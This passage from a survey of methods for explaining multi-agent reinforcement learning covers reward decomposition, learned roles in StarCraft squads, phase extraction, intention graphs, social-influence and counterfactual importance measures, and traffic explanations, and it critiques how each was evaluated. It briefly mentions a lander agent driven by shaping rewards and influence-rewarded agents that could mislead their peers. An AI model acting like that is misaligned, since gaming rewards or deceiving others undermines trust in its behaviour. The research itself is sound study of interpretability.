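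This resembles VDN with reward types in place of agents, and the learning method comes from earlier work on teams. But here the environment reports how much reward of each type the agent receives, so Q_c has a definite meaning. It is the total reward of type c that the agent can expect if it takes action a now and then follows its policy. Adding 5 to one type's value and subtracting 5 from another's would make both wrong. Anyone can check the values by having the agent take the action and then follow its policy, and averaging the total reward of each type over many runs.

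The parts are correct only if they are all calculated for the same future actions. An older method trained the value for each reward type as though the agent would pursue only that reward from the next step on. In a small grid game, an agent trained this way stood directly below a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall. Its value for gold was calculated as if it could still get the gold, and its value for treasure as if it could still get the treasure. Hitting the wall therefore seemed better than taking the treasure, which would have ended the game. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update the value for every reward type using the action that is best overall. They prove that in small problems these values converge to the correct ones.

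To explain why an agent prefers one action to another, they subtract the values type by type. Here is an invented example for one Marine:

| Reward type | Attack | Retreat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage dealt | 9 | 4 | +5 |
| Kills | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| Winning | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| Damage taken | −9 | −3 | −6 |
| Own death | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | 11 | 8 | +3 |

Five reasons may already be too many, so the method looks for the smallest set that is enough to justify the choice:

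1. Add up the reasons against attacking: 6 + 1 = 7.
2. Take the reasons for attacking, largest first, until they outweigh that total. Damage dealt alone is 5, which is too little, but damage dealt and kills together are 9. These two are the critical reasons in favor.
3. Leave out the smaller of the two, which leaves 5. Then find the fewest reasons against attacking that add up to more than 5. Damage taken is enough, at 6, and it shows why the Marine needed both reasons in favor.

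The explanation is then that the Marine attacks because it expects to deal more damage and get more kills, although it will take more damage. The explanation does not mention winning or the Marine's own death.

In the case studies, the method revealed problems that the total value had hidden. When an agent trained to land a spacecraft was close to the landing pad, avoiding a crash should have mattered most, but its choices depended almost entirely on small "shaping" rewards for speed and distance, which the designers had added to help it learn. In another agent, the value for a penalty was large and positive, although a penalty's value can't be positive. The researchers traced this error to the program that adjusts the network's weights.

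The same method could work for a squad. SMAC's reward already has separate parts for damage dealt, enemies killed and winning the battle. A program could compare two joint actions on each part, and a researcher could check the answer by counting kills. Without dividing credit among the units, this would explain why the team prefers one plan. The shared reward contains no information about how to divide that credit.

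### What 124 people could describe and predict

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward decomposition on 124 people who had not studied computer science or AI. They built a simple strategy game in which one agent, a tank, must attack something in one of four parts of the map each turn. The agent learned six reward types, for damaging or destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

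The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One saw only the game and the score. A second also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game map that most affect the agent's values. A third saw bars for each reward type and action, and a fourth saw both the saliency maps and the bars. Everyone went through the same 14 decisions. At each one, they first predicted what the agent would attack, a task called forward prediction, and then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. The researchers scored each prediction against what the agent actually did.

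At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. The group that saw everything scored significantly higher than the group with no explanation. People who saw reward bars also scored higher than people who didn't. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent was maximizing its score, 36 had seen the bars.

Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent predicted surprisingly heavy penalties for hitting its own side. It never attacked friendly units when it had another option. The penalties came from its training method, which learned values for an agent that sometimes acts at random, as this one did during training. Juozapaitis and colleagues had warned that this method produces misleading explanations for that reason. The bars accurately showed the agent's predictions, but those predictions assumed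 it would act at random more often than it did when participants watched it.

The explanations did not reliably help people predict the agent, and nobody got better at it over the 14 decisions. The results depended heavily on the situation:

| Decisions | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of people with no explanation predicted correctly |
| 4 | 77% of all participants were wrong; about two-thirds of those who were right had seen reward bars |
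| 6, 9 and 11 | The group with both explanations did worst, and the group with none did best |
| 10 and 12 | Every group did no better than guessing |

At decision 6, the right answer was the enemy with the least health. People with no explanation often guessed this simple rule, while some of those with both maps and bars tried to take everything they had seen into account. At every decision, having both also added more time than the maps alone and the bars alone did combined. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

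The study applies only indirectly to teams, because it involved one agent with four choices. Even then, each decision had up to 24 bars. Three Marines facing three enemies have up to 512 joint actions, so nobody could look at bars for all of them. Comparing two joint actions at a time, and showing only the smallest sufficient set of reasons, would keep the display short. But someone would have to choose which two to compare, and an observer who can't yet predict what the squad will do may not know which alternatives to ask about.

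## StarCraft squads: roles, phases and intentions

People usually describe a StarCraft battle by saying which unit lured the enemy away, when the squad spread out and what it was trying to do. Some researchers build roles into training, so that every agent has one at each moment. Others compress recordings of finished battles into phases, or use recordings to estimate how likely an agent is to reach a goal that an observer has suggested. People still choose the names of the roles, phases and goals, and only the research on goals checks those names against the recordings.

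### Learning roles

*ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) extends QMIX by giving every agent a role, a point in a three-dimensional space. At each step, one network takes the agent's current observation and outputs a bell-shaped distribution over that space, from which the role is drawn at random. Another network turns the role into some of the weights of the network that chooses the agent's actions. Agents with similar roles therefore tend to act alike, and an agent can change roles during a battle.

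To stop roles from changing too quickly, the researchers require them to be "identifiable" from an agent's behavior over time. They train a further network to guess the role from what the agent has seen and done so far, and training reduces

distance[ p(ρ | current observation), q(ρ | history, current observation) ]

where ρ is the role, p is the distribution the program draws it from, and q is the guess. A role that jumps around is hard to guess from the past, so training favors roles that last.

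Wang and colleagues derive this penalty from mutual information, which here measures how much an agent's history reveals about its role once its current observation is known. In ROMA that amount is always zero, because the program draws the role from the current observation alone. The penalty can still make roles steadier, but they are "identifiable" only in the sense that a network trained alongside the agents can guess them, and the researchers did not test whether people could.

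Another penalty encourages specialization. For every pair of agents, either one agent's role must be easy to guess from the other's history, or their histories must have a high learned dissimilarity score. Training also keeps these scores low overall, which favors a few groups of similar agents over many different ones.

The penalties helped the team learn. On a map where one healing unit, two Marauders and seven Marines face a stronger army, the team never won without them. With the penalties, the healer's role had become distinct from the others by six million training steps, and the team started to win. The dissimilarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.96 between units of different types and 0.08 between units of the same type. The researchers suggest that a cutoff on this score could be used to define when a behavior counts as a role. But an observer could sort these units without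 a score, since only one heals. The researchers report no scores for a squad of identical units, where roles would be harder to spot.

### Naming the roles afterwards

The researchers did look at the roles of identical units in a battle between ten Marines and eleven enemy Marines:

| Step | What the Marines' roles group by | The researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position | Forming an arc, so that more Marines can reach the enemy's front line |
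| 8 | Remaining health | Protecting injured Marines |
| 19 | Health and position | Protecting dying Marines and taking turns to fire |

On another map, one Zealot's role was far from all the others. The researchers interpreted this as the squad sacrificing the Zealot to set off the enemy's Banelings, which explode.

These interpretations fit the scenes, but the network that produces the roles reads each unit's position and health, so roles that sort by position and health may just summarize the units' situations. The dead Marines also form a group, though few people would call being dead a role. A role's meaning also changes during the battle. Two Marines with similar roles are probably close together at step 1 and probably have similar health at step 8.

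Some of the same researchers later defined roles more strictly, by the actions each role allows (*RODE*; Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2020). They first trained a network to predict what an agent would observe next and what reward the team would get, given the agent's action and its teammates' actions. Actions with similar effects got similar codes from this network, and a clustering program then grouped the codes.

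On the corridor map, six Zealots face 24 Zerglings, which gives each Zealot 30 possible actions. The program finds three groups among these actions, and each group becomes a role: attacking, moving north or east (toward the enemy), and moving south or west (away from it). The program adds actions that fit no group to every role. A role selector assigns each Zealot a role, every five steps on most maps, and the Zealot can take only that role's actions until the next assignment. An observer who knows that a Zealot has the attack role can be fairly sure that it won't walk away in the next few steps, a prediction that ROMA's roles don't support.

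The restriction also helped the team win. When the researchers grouped the actions at random, the team did no better than QMIX on the three hardest maps. But the researchers chose the number of roles themselves, using three when all the enemies were of one type, five when the enemies were mixed, and two when there was only one enemy.

### Would two observers choose the same names?

Neither paper tested this, although RODE contains a small accidental example. In the corridor battle, the Zealots first move to the edges of the map. One of them draws away most of the enemies and dies, and the rest alternate between attacking and retreating. Wang and colleagues label moving to the edges as Role 2 and retreating as Role 0 in one passage, then swap the labels in another passage about the same battle. This is probably a slip, but the attack role has the same number both times. That role contains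 only attacks, so it is hard to mislabel, whereas a step south could be a retreat or a move to a better position, depending on where everyone is standing.

Observers probably find it harder to agree on the purpose of a movement than on the movement itself. Two people watching the ten Marines would likely agree that the healthiest ones move forward while the others back away and keep firing. But one might say the healthy Marines are protecting the injured, and the other might say they are being aggressive because they can take more risks.

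A simple study could measure the agreement. Researchers could color the units by role in a set of recordings and ask two groups to name the roles independently. They could then give a third group the names and ask which unit has which role in new battles, shown without the colors. If the third group can't tell, the names don't help people recognize the roles, even if the first two groups chose the same words.

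### From recordings to phases

The program in *MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) needs only recordings of what the agents did. The researchers recorded 1,000 runs of a trained team in each of four scenarios. In the two StarCraft scenarios, four siege tanks either fight four enemies on the way to one target or travel through eight points on a larger map. The other two are simpler movement games, in which agents balance a ball on a platform or get past barriers together.

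The program produces a strategy in four stages:

1. It stores each joint action with its time and compares it with the patterns already in memory. If one matches closely enough, the program merges the two, and otherwise it stores a new pattern. It then does the same for whole runs, with a much looser threshold for a match.
2. It divides a stored run into time windows and averages the actions within each one.
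3. It keeps only the actions that at least two agents share in a window.
4. It merges neighboring windows that contain the same actions.

For the tanks with one target, the first stage reduced 37,647 recorded steps to 8,012 patterns of joint action and 48 patterns of whole runs. This is one of the resulting strategies:

| Steps | Shared actions | Interpretation in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | West | Away from enemies |
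| 4–6 | South, north | Spread out |
| 7–9 | West | Away from enemies |
| 10–12 | East | Advance |
| 13–30 | Attack enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3 in turn | Focus fire |

The memory contains actions, times and whether the team won, but no positions or health. "Away from enemies" can't come from it, because that description requires knowing where the enemies were. "Focus fire" means several units shoot at the same enemy, but the filter requires only two of the four tanks to do so.

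The filter also removes anything one agent does alone. MEASE would therefore leave out the Zealot luring the enemies away in the corridor battle, which is perhaps the most important thing to know about that squad.

The strategy for the longer tank scenario has a different problem. It lasts 254 steps, but the 1,000 recordings contain 44,500 steps in total, or about 45 per run, so it is either from a rare run or not from these recordings. The same sequence of actions, with the enemies numbered differently, appears in the program's predecessor, *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024). In that paper, a second controller guided the tanks between the eight points, so the strategy may partly explain that controller's behavior.

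In this strategy, two tanks seem to do nothing from step 77 onward, probably because the enemy had destroyed them. The table shows only "no-op", so a reader has to work out that the squad lost half its tanks.

### A script that wins

To test the strategies, Wai and colleagues had agents follow one of them as a script in ten sets of 1,000 battles. They also tried altered versions, in which the changed steps match the scenario with one target.

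| What the tanks followed | Battles won |
|---|---|
| The trained team's own policy | 93.7% |
| The extracted script | 93.2% |
| A script that spreads out west and north instead of south and north | 88.1% |
| A script with a different move at step 8 | 69.9% |
| A script without spreading out | 19.8% |

The abstract describes this as 93% of the trained team's performance, which undersells it, since 93.2 is more than 99% of 93.7.

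The result is better evidence that the scenario hardly varies than that the explanation captures how the team coordinates, though the researchers take it as strong evidence for the explanation. The trained networks choose actions based on what each tank observes, while the script depends only on the time. If the script wins as often as the networks, the enemy must do nearly the same thing in every battle. Wai and colleagues list both StarCraft scenarios as low in randomness and both movement games as high. They don't report a replay test for the movement games, where objects start in random places. A fixed script for balancing a ball would presumably fail whenever the target was somewhere new.

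The test therefore shows little about how the trained team would react to a surprise. If the enemy came from the south, the tanks might turn to face it, or might drive west and spread out as usual because they had never seen anything else in training. The script would be the same in both cases. The researchers could have moved the enemy's starting position or removed one tank, then checked whether the trained team still matched the script.

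As with the decision trees, a high win rate doesn't show that the script acts like the team, and the researchers don't report how often its actions matched the team's in the 1,000 recordings.

The altered scripts show that spreading out matters to a squad that can't adapt. It may matter less to the trained team, which could respond to a missed step by moving apart a moment later. The researchers could have tested this by blocking the trained team's spreading moves and letting it continue from there.

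### Ratings from 31 people

In the user study, 31 people watched ten StarCraft runs, first without explanations and then with them. They rated six statements from 1 to 5. For the scenario with one target, the median ratings were 3.9 for clarity and 3.8 for both usefulness and satisfaction. For the longer scenario, they were 4.0 for clarity, 3.9 for usefulness and 3.8 for satisfaction.

Participants always saw the explained version second, when they already knew what would happen in the clip. The paper gives no scores for the first viewing, and there was no competing explanation for comparison. One of the statements was that the explanation "contains accurate information", which participants could judge only by checking the explanation against the clip. They could not know whether the clip or the explanation was typical of the team.

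The researchers did not ask anyone to make predictions. They could have paused an unseen battle at step 12 and asked which enemy the tanks would attack first. With four enemies, random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The 2024 study used the same six statements for five games per scenario, making 30 ratings for each scenario. It reported overall agreement of 86.67% for a simple four-tank battle and 83.33% for the longer scenario, but not the number of participants. The percentages equal 26 and 25 out of 30, so they may be the share of statements that passed an agreement threshold rather than the share of people who agreed.

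### Testing a guess about what an agent wants

Labels like "advance" and "protect the injured" are guesses about agents' goals. Separate research tests such guesses using policy graphs, which are built from recordings much as the rescue robots' policy abstractions were. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, by Domenech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues, applies these graphs to cooperating agents.

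Researchers can also turn a graph back into an agent that looks up its current state and does what the original agent usually did in that state. *Policy Graphs in Action* checks its explanations by comparing such agents with the originals. This is a harder test than MEASE's replay, because the copy has to respond to its situation.

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) adds desires and intentions to policy graphs. Its examples come from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. A desire is a pair ⟨S_d, a_d⟩, where S_d is a set of states and a_d is the action that fulfills the desire in those states. For the desire to serve soup, S_d contains every state in which the agent is holding soup and facing the serving counter, and a_d is "interact".

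The observer proposes a desire, and the program calculates how often the agent reaches the states relevant to that desire and how often it takes the relevant action there. If an agent often stands at the counter with soup but never hands it over, that is evidence that it lacks the desire. If it never gets there with soup, the data don't show whether it has the desire.

Both cases may have occurred in a kitchen where a wall separates the cooks. One agent, trained with reinforcement learning, never fulfilled the desire to serve but often fulfilled the two desires about cooking. Perhaps its partner did the serving, since the researchers say cooks in this kitchen benefit from specializing. Another agent was never in a position to fulfill any of the three desires, and the researchers call its behavior unexplainable. It may only be that these three desires don't explain it, since the agent might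 have been doing something useful that nobody had proposed, such as passing ingredients.

### When an intention is justified

Agents spend most of their time in states where they can't fulfill a desire immediately, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues define an intention for the states that come before. It is the probability that the agent will go on to fulfill the desire:

I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path)

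The sum covers every path from s to a state in S_d, leaving out paths that fulfill the desire along the way.

Suppose an agent with empty hands picks up an onion half the time and a dish otherwise. Once it has an onion, it reaches the pot 80% of the time, and at the pot it adds the onion 90% of the time. If it never tries again after a failure, its intention to cook is 0.90 when it is at the pot with an onion, 0.72 when it has an onion elsewhere, and 0.36 when its hands are empty.

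The user then sets a commitment threshold, and the program attributes an intention only when the probability is at least that high. With a threshold of 0.5, this agent intends to cook from the moment it picks up the onion. With 0.3, it intends to cook even while its hands are empty. A lower threshold explains more of the agent's behavior, but more of the attributed intentions go unfulfilled. When the agent decided to cook therefore depends on the user's threshold as well as the data.

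The formula also has no time limit. A cook that repeats the same routine will eventually add another onion to the pot from almost any state, so the exact sum would be close to 1 nearly everywhere, even while the cook is delivering soup. The program partly avoids this by dropping contributions below a small cutoff, usually 0.0001, but the cutoff depends on a path's probability rather than its length. Counting only paths of, for example, 20 steps or fewer would come closer to what people mean by an intention.

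Even with a time limit, a high probability is weak evidence if an agent acting at random would have one too. In a cramped kitchen, a cook that moves at random will sometimes bump into the pot while holding an onion. The observer should therefore compare the agent's probability with that of a random agent in the same state. The number of observations also matters, because an agent with a true rate of only 50% would still serve soup on all three of its chances one time in eight.

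The partner also affects the result, because the graph records what happens after each of the agent's actions, and the other cook causes some of it. An agent may have a high intention to serve only because its partner reliably fills the pot. With a new partner, that intention could drop even if the agent's own policy stayed the same.

The same approach could test the names that researchers gave to StarCraft roles. If the healthiest Marines move forward to protect the injured, they should move forward more often when a teammate is badly hurt than when the whole squad is healthy, with the enemy at the same distance. If they move forward just as often, "protecting" is the wrong word, even though the videos would look the same.

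## Cleanup and Harvest: measuring who influences whom

The claim that a Marine protects its teammates is partly about influence, because it implies that what happens to one agent changes what another does. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues quantified how much one agent's action influences another's behavior. They used the measure mainly to train agents, but it also identified moments when one agent was signaling to another. It misses effects that are delayed or pass through the environment, and a high score doesn't mean that anyone benefited. Later measures address some of these problems, though few researchers have tested them with people.

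### Two games about apples

Both games have five agents, and each agent earns 1 point for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, so a patch that the agents strip too quickly stays bare. Agents can also fire a "fining beam", which takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from its target.

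Each agent has its own reward, unlike the agents in a StarCraft squad, which share one. An agent does better in the short run by leaving the cleaning to others or by grabbing every apple it can reach, but they all earn more if everyone cooperates. Each agent also sees only part of the map.

### The influence measure

The measure answers a question about two agents, A and B: how would B's action change if A had acted differently in the same situation? It compares two sets of probabilities. One is how likely B is to take each action b, given what A actually did (a) and B's own situation (s, meaning what B sees and remembers). The other is the same thing averaged over everything A might have done, weighted by how likely A was to do it:

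influence of A on B = Σ p(b | a, s) × log[ p(b | a, s) / p(b | s) ]

This sum over all of B's actions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero if A's action makes no difference to B. An agent's total influence is the sum of these divergences over all the agents it can influence.

Suppose B can go up or stay put. B goes up 90% of the time after A moves toward the apples, and 50% of the time on average over A's possible actions. A's influence on B is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats.

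The average depends on A's habits, which makes the number easy to misread. In this invented example, B always responds to A in the same way, going up 90% of the time if A moves and 10% of the time if A stays. Only A's habits differ between the rows:

| How often A moves | How often B goes up on average | Influence when A moves | Influence when A stays | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
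| 90% | 82% | 0.03 | 1.24 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 89% | Below 0.001 | 1.69 | 0.02 |

A reliable agent therefore appears to have almost no influence, even if its teammate depends on it completely. To find out how much B depends on A, an observer would do better to directly compare how B behaves after each of A's actions. This comparison gives 90% against 10% in every row.

### Training agents to be influential

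Jaques and colleagues added the influence score to each agent's own reward and tried three versions. In the basic version, agents designated as influencers act first, and the others see their actions before choosing their own. In the second, agents send each other symbols and earn the influence reward for messages that change what others do. In the third, each agent learns to predict the others' actions and uses these predictions to estimate its influence, so it needs no access to their networks.

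The table shows the total reward for all five agents at the end of training. "Inequity aversion" is an earlier method that penalizes agents when their rewards differ too much and requires them to see each other's rewards.

| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agents | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, messages | 166 | 951 |
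| Influence, learned predictions | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat the standard agents in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. Total reward can be misleading. In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to collect apples, and the group scored very highly because it had one fewer agent overusing the patch. The researchers left those runs out.

In another small test, one agent is trapped in a box and a second agent can either let it out or eat apples. Standard agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, and the influence score jumped when they did. This confirms that the reward encourages actions with a large effect on others, though in this test that action was also the helpful one.

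### Signals the researchers could describe

To see how influence led to cooperation, the researchers watched high-scoring runs. In one Cleanup run, only the purple agent had the influence reward. The others wandered while they waited for apples to appear, but purple moved only when going after an apple. At one moment of high influence, purple moved toward an apple that a yellow agent couldn't see, and yellow changed its plans. At another, purple turned away from the apple patch while an agent that had been cleaning the river couldn't see whether any apples had grown. The researchers describe purple's movements as a binary code for whether there are apples, and report a similar effect in Harvest.

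The score shows that yellow's plans changed, but the researchers inferred the signal's meaning from the scene. They could have tested that interpretation by making purple move when there was no apple and checking whether yellow still headed that way.

In the version with messages, an agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. In those steps, the symbols and the listeners' next actions were closely related. An observer could therefore use influence to choose which moments to watch, much as HIGHLIGHTS uses its importance score.

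Agents that were more often influenced by messages also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds. The researchers take this as evidence that the messages were useful. Another possible explanation is that better-trained agents are better at both listening and collecting apples.

### From reward to explanation

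When influence is used as a training reward, it changes what the agents do. To use it as an explanation, a researcher would calculate it for an existing team without changing how the team behaves. Jaques and colleagues mostly used it as a reward, and they didn't test whether the scores helped anyone understand or predict the agents.

The signaling examples are weaker evidence for the second use than they seem. The purple agent was rewarded for making its movements matter to others, which probably explains why it stood still the rest of the time. Neighbors can infer less from the movements of an ordinary agent that wanders, so in a team of such agents the measure might not reveal anything a person could describe.

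The basic version also needs agents that take turns and can see each other's actions, but in most of the teams described so far, agents act at the same time. A researcher could use the version with learned predictions instead, but its scores would be only as good as the predictions.

### What the measure misses

In Cleanup, cleaning the river is the most useful thing an agent can do for the others, but the measure would mostly fail to capture it. The formula holds B's situation fixed and varies only A's current action, so cleaning counts only if B reacts at once. When apples appear later and B goes to pick them, the formula treats them as part of B's situation and doesn't connect them to A. The version with learned predictions extends only one step ahead, which is still far too short.

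*MAGIC* (2026) deals with this by looking further ahead. It replaces one agent's action with several alternatives while keeping the other agents' actions the same, uses a learned model of the game to predict what follows, and measures how much the teammates' futures differ. This can capture effects that pass through the environment, but only if the learned model is accurate over many steps. Like the original measure, it is used only during training.

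Common causes are a problem mainly for the version with learned predictions. If A and B both head for the same new apple, A's movement predicts B's even though B would have gone anyway. Jaques and colleagues argue that taking into account what A could see removes this problem, because A's action then adds no information about the apple. The argument is sound, but the model still has to learn what B does when A ignores an apple. If A almost never ignores one, the recordings contain few examples to learn from. Someone who has only a video, and doesn't know what each agent could see, would find it even harder to tell influence from a common cause.

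Influence can also be harmful. An agent may make others run away by firing its fining beam, or change where they go by blocking a path. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the influence reward counts any effect on others, whether or not it benefits anyone. Jaques and colleagues accept that this is a problem for the basic version but argue that it doesn't apply to messages, because listeners learn only from their own apples and can ignore a useless message. They add that this may depend on the agents meeting repeatedly, since a liar loses its influence only if its victims meet it again. *MAGIC* ties its influence reward to advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual one.

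### Making one agent act at random

Another way to measure an agent's importance is to make it act at random and see how much reward the team loses. This accounts for harmful influence directly, because it measures the team's reward instead of how the agent's teammates react.

*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called EMAI to measure how important each agent is to its team. Testing every agent at every step would take too many runs, so EMAI trains a second set of agents, one for each member of the team. At each step, each of these masking agents decides whether to replace its partner's action with a random one. Training rewards them for replacing as many actions as possible while keeping the team's total reward close to normal. An agent whose actions they rarely replace is important.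 The method needs only the team's observations and actions, not its networks.

To check the results, the researchers randomized the most important agent at each step and compared the change in reward with that from randomizing an agent picked at random. EMAI beat three other methods on all seven tasks, which included StarCraft battles and simulated soccer. One of the three used learned value shares, like QMIX's. In a battle of 27 Marines against 30, the other methods' choices were about as good as random ones, or worse.

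This test favors EMAI because its training also randomizes actions. Two other tests are more independent of that training. When the researchers added noise to the chosen agent's observations in the 27-Marine battle, the team lost 1.41 points of reward when EMAI chose the agent and at most 0.48 when other methods did. When they replaced the chosen agent's actions with ones from successful games, the team gained 1.11 points with EMAI and at most 0.90 with the other methods.

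Even an accurate importance score can mislead. A rescue robot waiting beside a narrow passage may contribute nothing, yet seem important because it could block everyone else if it moved at random. If two agents are cleaning the river and one would be enough, randomizing either one barely lowers the reward. The masking agents would probably learn to randomize one and leave the other alone, and chance in training might determine which one seemed important.

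Chen and colleagues also tested EMAI by showing 36 people replays in which different methods had marked the important agents. Of these participants, 75% said EMAI's choices were closer to human intuition, and 58% found it helpful for spotting flaws in the team's strategy. The study did not ask participants to predict anything. Agreement with their intuition is also a poor standard for a method meant to show them something they would have missed. In the soccer example, the marked player was usually the one with the ball, whom viewers would probably have picked anyway. The Marines at the edges of the squad, which spread out to surround the enemy, are a more useful example.

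*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025), which is a different method from *MAGIC* despite the name, builds a similar kind of masking into training. Each agent learns which of its situations are critical, meaning that a random action there would hurt performance, and the agents share what they find so that they don't all explore the same situations.

The evaluation has several problems:

- Random actions in the situations that the method picked as critical cut the reward by 15–16%, compared with about 12% for an earlier method, StateMask. A larger drop is better here, as the paper explains, but the same passage praises MAGIC-MASK for the "smallest degradation".
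- The methods also produce agents of different skill, so some of the difference may come from the agents and not from the explanations.
- The score called fidelity, 0.92 against 0.78 in Pong, measures how similarly the agents behave, not how closely an explanation matches a policy.
- The paper is inconsistent about whether a high or a low mask value makes a situation critical.
- In Pong, each agent plays in its own copy of the game, so there is no teamwork to explain.

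Maliha and Hougen did no tests with people and say that they plan to.

### Effects that pass through other agents

If a team would have won had one agent acted differently, that agent's alternative action may have been better in itself, or it may only have prompted a better response from someone else. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) separates these two possibilities by comparing three versions of the same events. In its example, an AI recommends treatments for a hospital patient with sepsis, and a clinician can accept or override them. The AI recommended treatment C, the clinician accepted it, and the patient died. The question is whether treatment E would have been better.

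| Version | AI's recommendation | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alternative | E | Whatever they would have done after E |
| 2. What happened | C | What they did |
| 3. Mixed | C | What they do in version 1 |

The effect through the clinician is the difference in outcome between versions 3 and 2. Suppose the clinician would have rejected E and given a third treatment that saved the patient. The patient also survives in version 3, so the whole benefit came from the clinician's reaction. If the clinician would have accepted E, in version 3 they accept C, the patient dies as before, and the effect through the clinician is zero.

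The influence measure leaves out this quantity, which follows an action's effects over many steps to an outcome that matters. Estimating it also requires a stronger assumption. To replay the same events with one thing changed, the method has to keep the luck the same, but recordings can't show how that luck would have played out with the change. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the possible results can be ordered so that a higher draw of luck never leads to a lower-ranked result. When they deliberately used a wrong order in a simple movement game, their estimates were sometimes well off.

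Triantafyllou and colleagues then tried the method on simulated patients who died, looking at alternative actions that would have saved the patient at least 80% of the time. Even when the clinician trusted the AI fairly strongly, nearly 40% of the AI's alternatives worked mostly through the clinician's reaction. The effect fell to zero when the clinician always accepted the AI's advice, as it should. But the clinician was also simulated, with a setting for how much it trusted the AI, and no people took part. They say it is important to check that such measures agree with human intuitions before anyone uses them in practice.

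*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, divides an action's total effect into parts. In one simulated case, overriding the AI at step 10 and giving drugs that raise blood pressure instead of putting the patient on a ventilator would have had an 82% chance of saving the patient. About 46% of that effect came from later decisions by the AI and the clinician, and the rest from changes in the patient's condition. The method then uses Shapley values to divide the first part among the agents, and divides the second according to how much the patient's condition at each time contributed. The paper also demonstrates the method on a grid game in which a language model gives instructions to two trained agents.

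The two parts don't add up to the total if a researcher measures each one alone. The researcher has to measure the second part as what would be lost if everyone still changed their later decisions but the patient's body had never received the different treatment. This measure is correct but hard to explain to a doctor in one sentence.

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) combines similar ideas in one program. It scores each agent's contribution to the result, calculates a "synergy index" for how much the team achieves beyond its members' separate contributions, and writes a plain-language summary. Weinberg tested it on four kinds of team and reports an average of 0.79 seconds per dataset.

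The claim that MACIE "accurately attributes outcomes" rests on an average score of 5.07 with a standard deviation below 0.05. These figures measure the size and spread of the scores, not their accuracy. To show that the scores are accurate, Weinberg would need a game in which the true contributions are known, such as one with an agent programmed to do nothing. MACIE's written summaries are meant for people, but the paper's overview of its evidence doesn't mention any tests with them.

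### Cars in simulated traffic

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a method for explaining why a self-driving car acted as it did. CEMA simulates many versions of what might have happened and looks for what best accounts for the car's decision. It needs only a model that can predict how traffic develops, not a causal diagram drawn up in advance.

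CEMA has better evidence from human participants than most of the methods above. In a user study, its explanations increased participants' trust in autonomous vehicles, and people rated them as highly as good explanations written by other participants. But more trust is only good if it is warranted, and neither result shows that people could predict what the car would do next.

Its 2025 successor is AXIS, the driving-simulator system described earlier. AXIS adds no evidence from people, because its evaluation used a language model in place of human participants.

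CEMA explained a single car's motion planning. In AXIS, each vehicle followed its own search-based planner, with no joint training or common goal, so neither system explained a team. Drivers do react to each other, but explaining that a car "slowed down because the car ahead was turning" is simpler than explaining agents that have learned to depend on each other.

AXIS could still be used on trained teams. Gyevnár and colleagues say it only needs a simulator in which someone can override an agent's actions and let events continue from there, which most multi-agent training environments allow. In Cleanup, a researcher could remove the agent that does most of the cleaning and count how many apples the others collect over the next few hundred steps. This would capture the delayed effect that the influence measure misses. The others might also start cleaning the river themselves, which would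 show that the group could do the cleaning without that agent.

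## Large populations: flights and language-model agents

The rescue-robot programs drew charts for teams of up to 19 robots. A day's air traffic can involve thousands of flights, and in July 2026 about 1,200 language-model agents left behind more than 70,000 messages and files. An explanation of a population that size has to leave out nearly all of its members, and each way of doing so hides something different. Unlike neural policies, the July agents wrote down reasons in plain language. But the record was so long that the investigators had AI systems do most of the reading, and the investigators say those systems were often unreliable.

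### Forty flights and one crowded sector

Air traffic planners try to keep the number of aircraft in each sector of airspace within its capacity. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (2022) describes multi-agent systems that clear "hot spots" in dense traffic, for example by holding flights, and reduce overall delay. A controller who received a plan from such a system would probably want to know why it delays one flight and not another.

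In this invented example, each flight is a learning agent. Forty flights are scheduled to enter a sector in an hour when it can take only 30, so ten of them take a one-hour delay. Any of the roughly 848 million ways to choose those ten would keep the sector within capacity. So "Flight 17 is late because the sector was full" is true but explains little, since the sector was just as full for the 30 flights that left on time.

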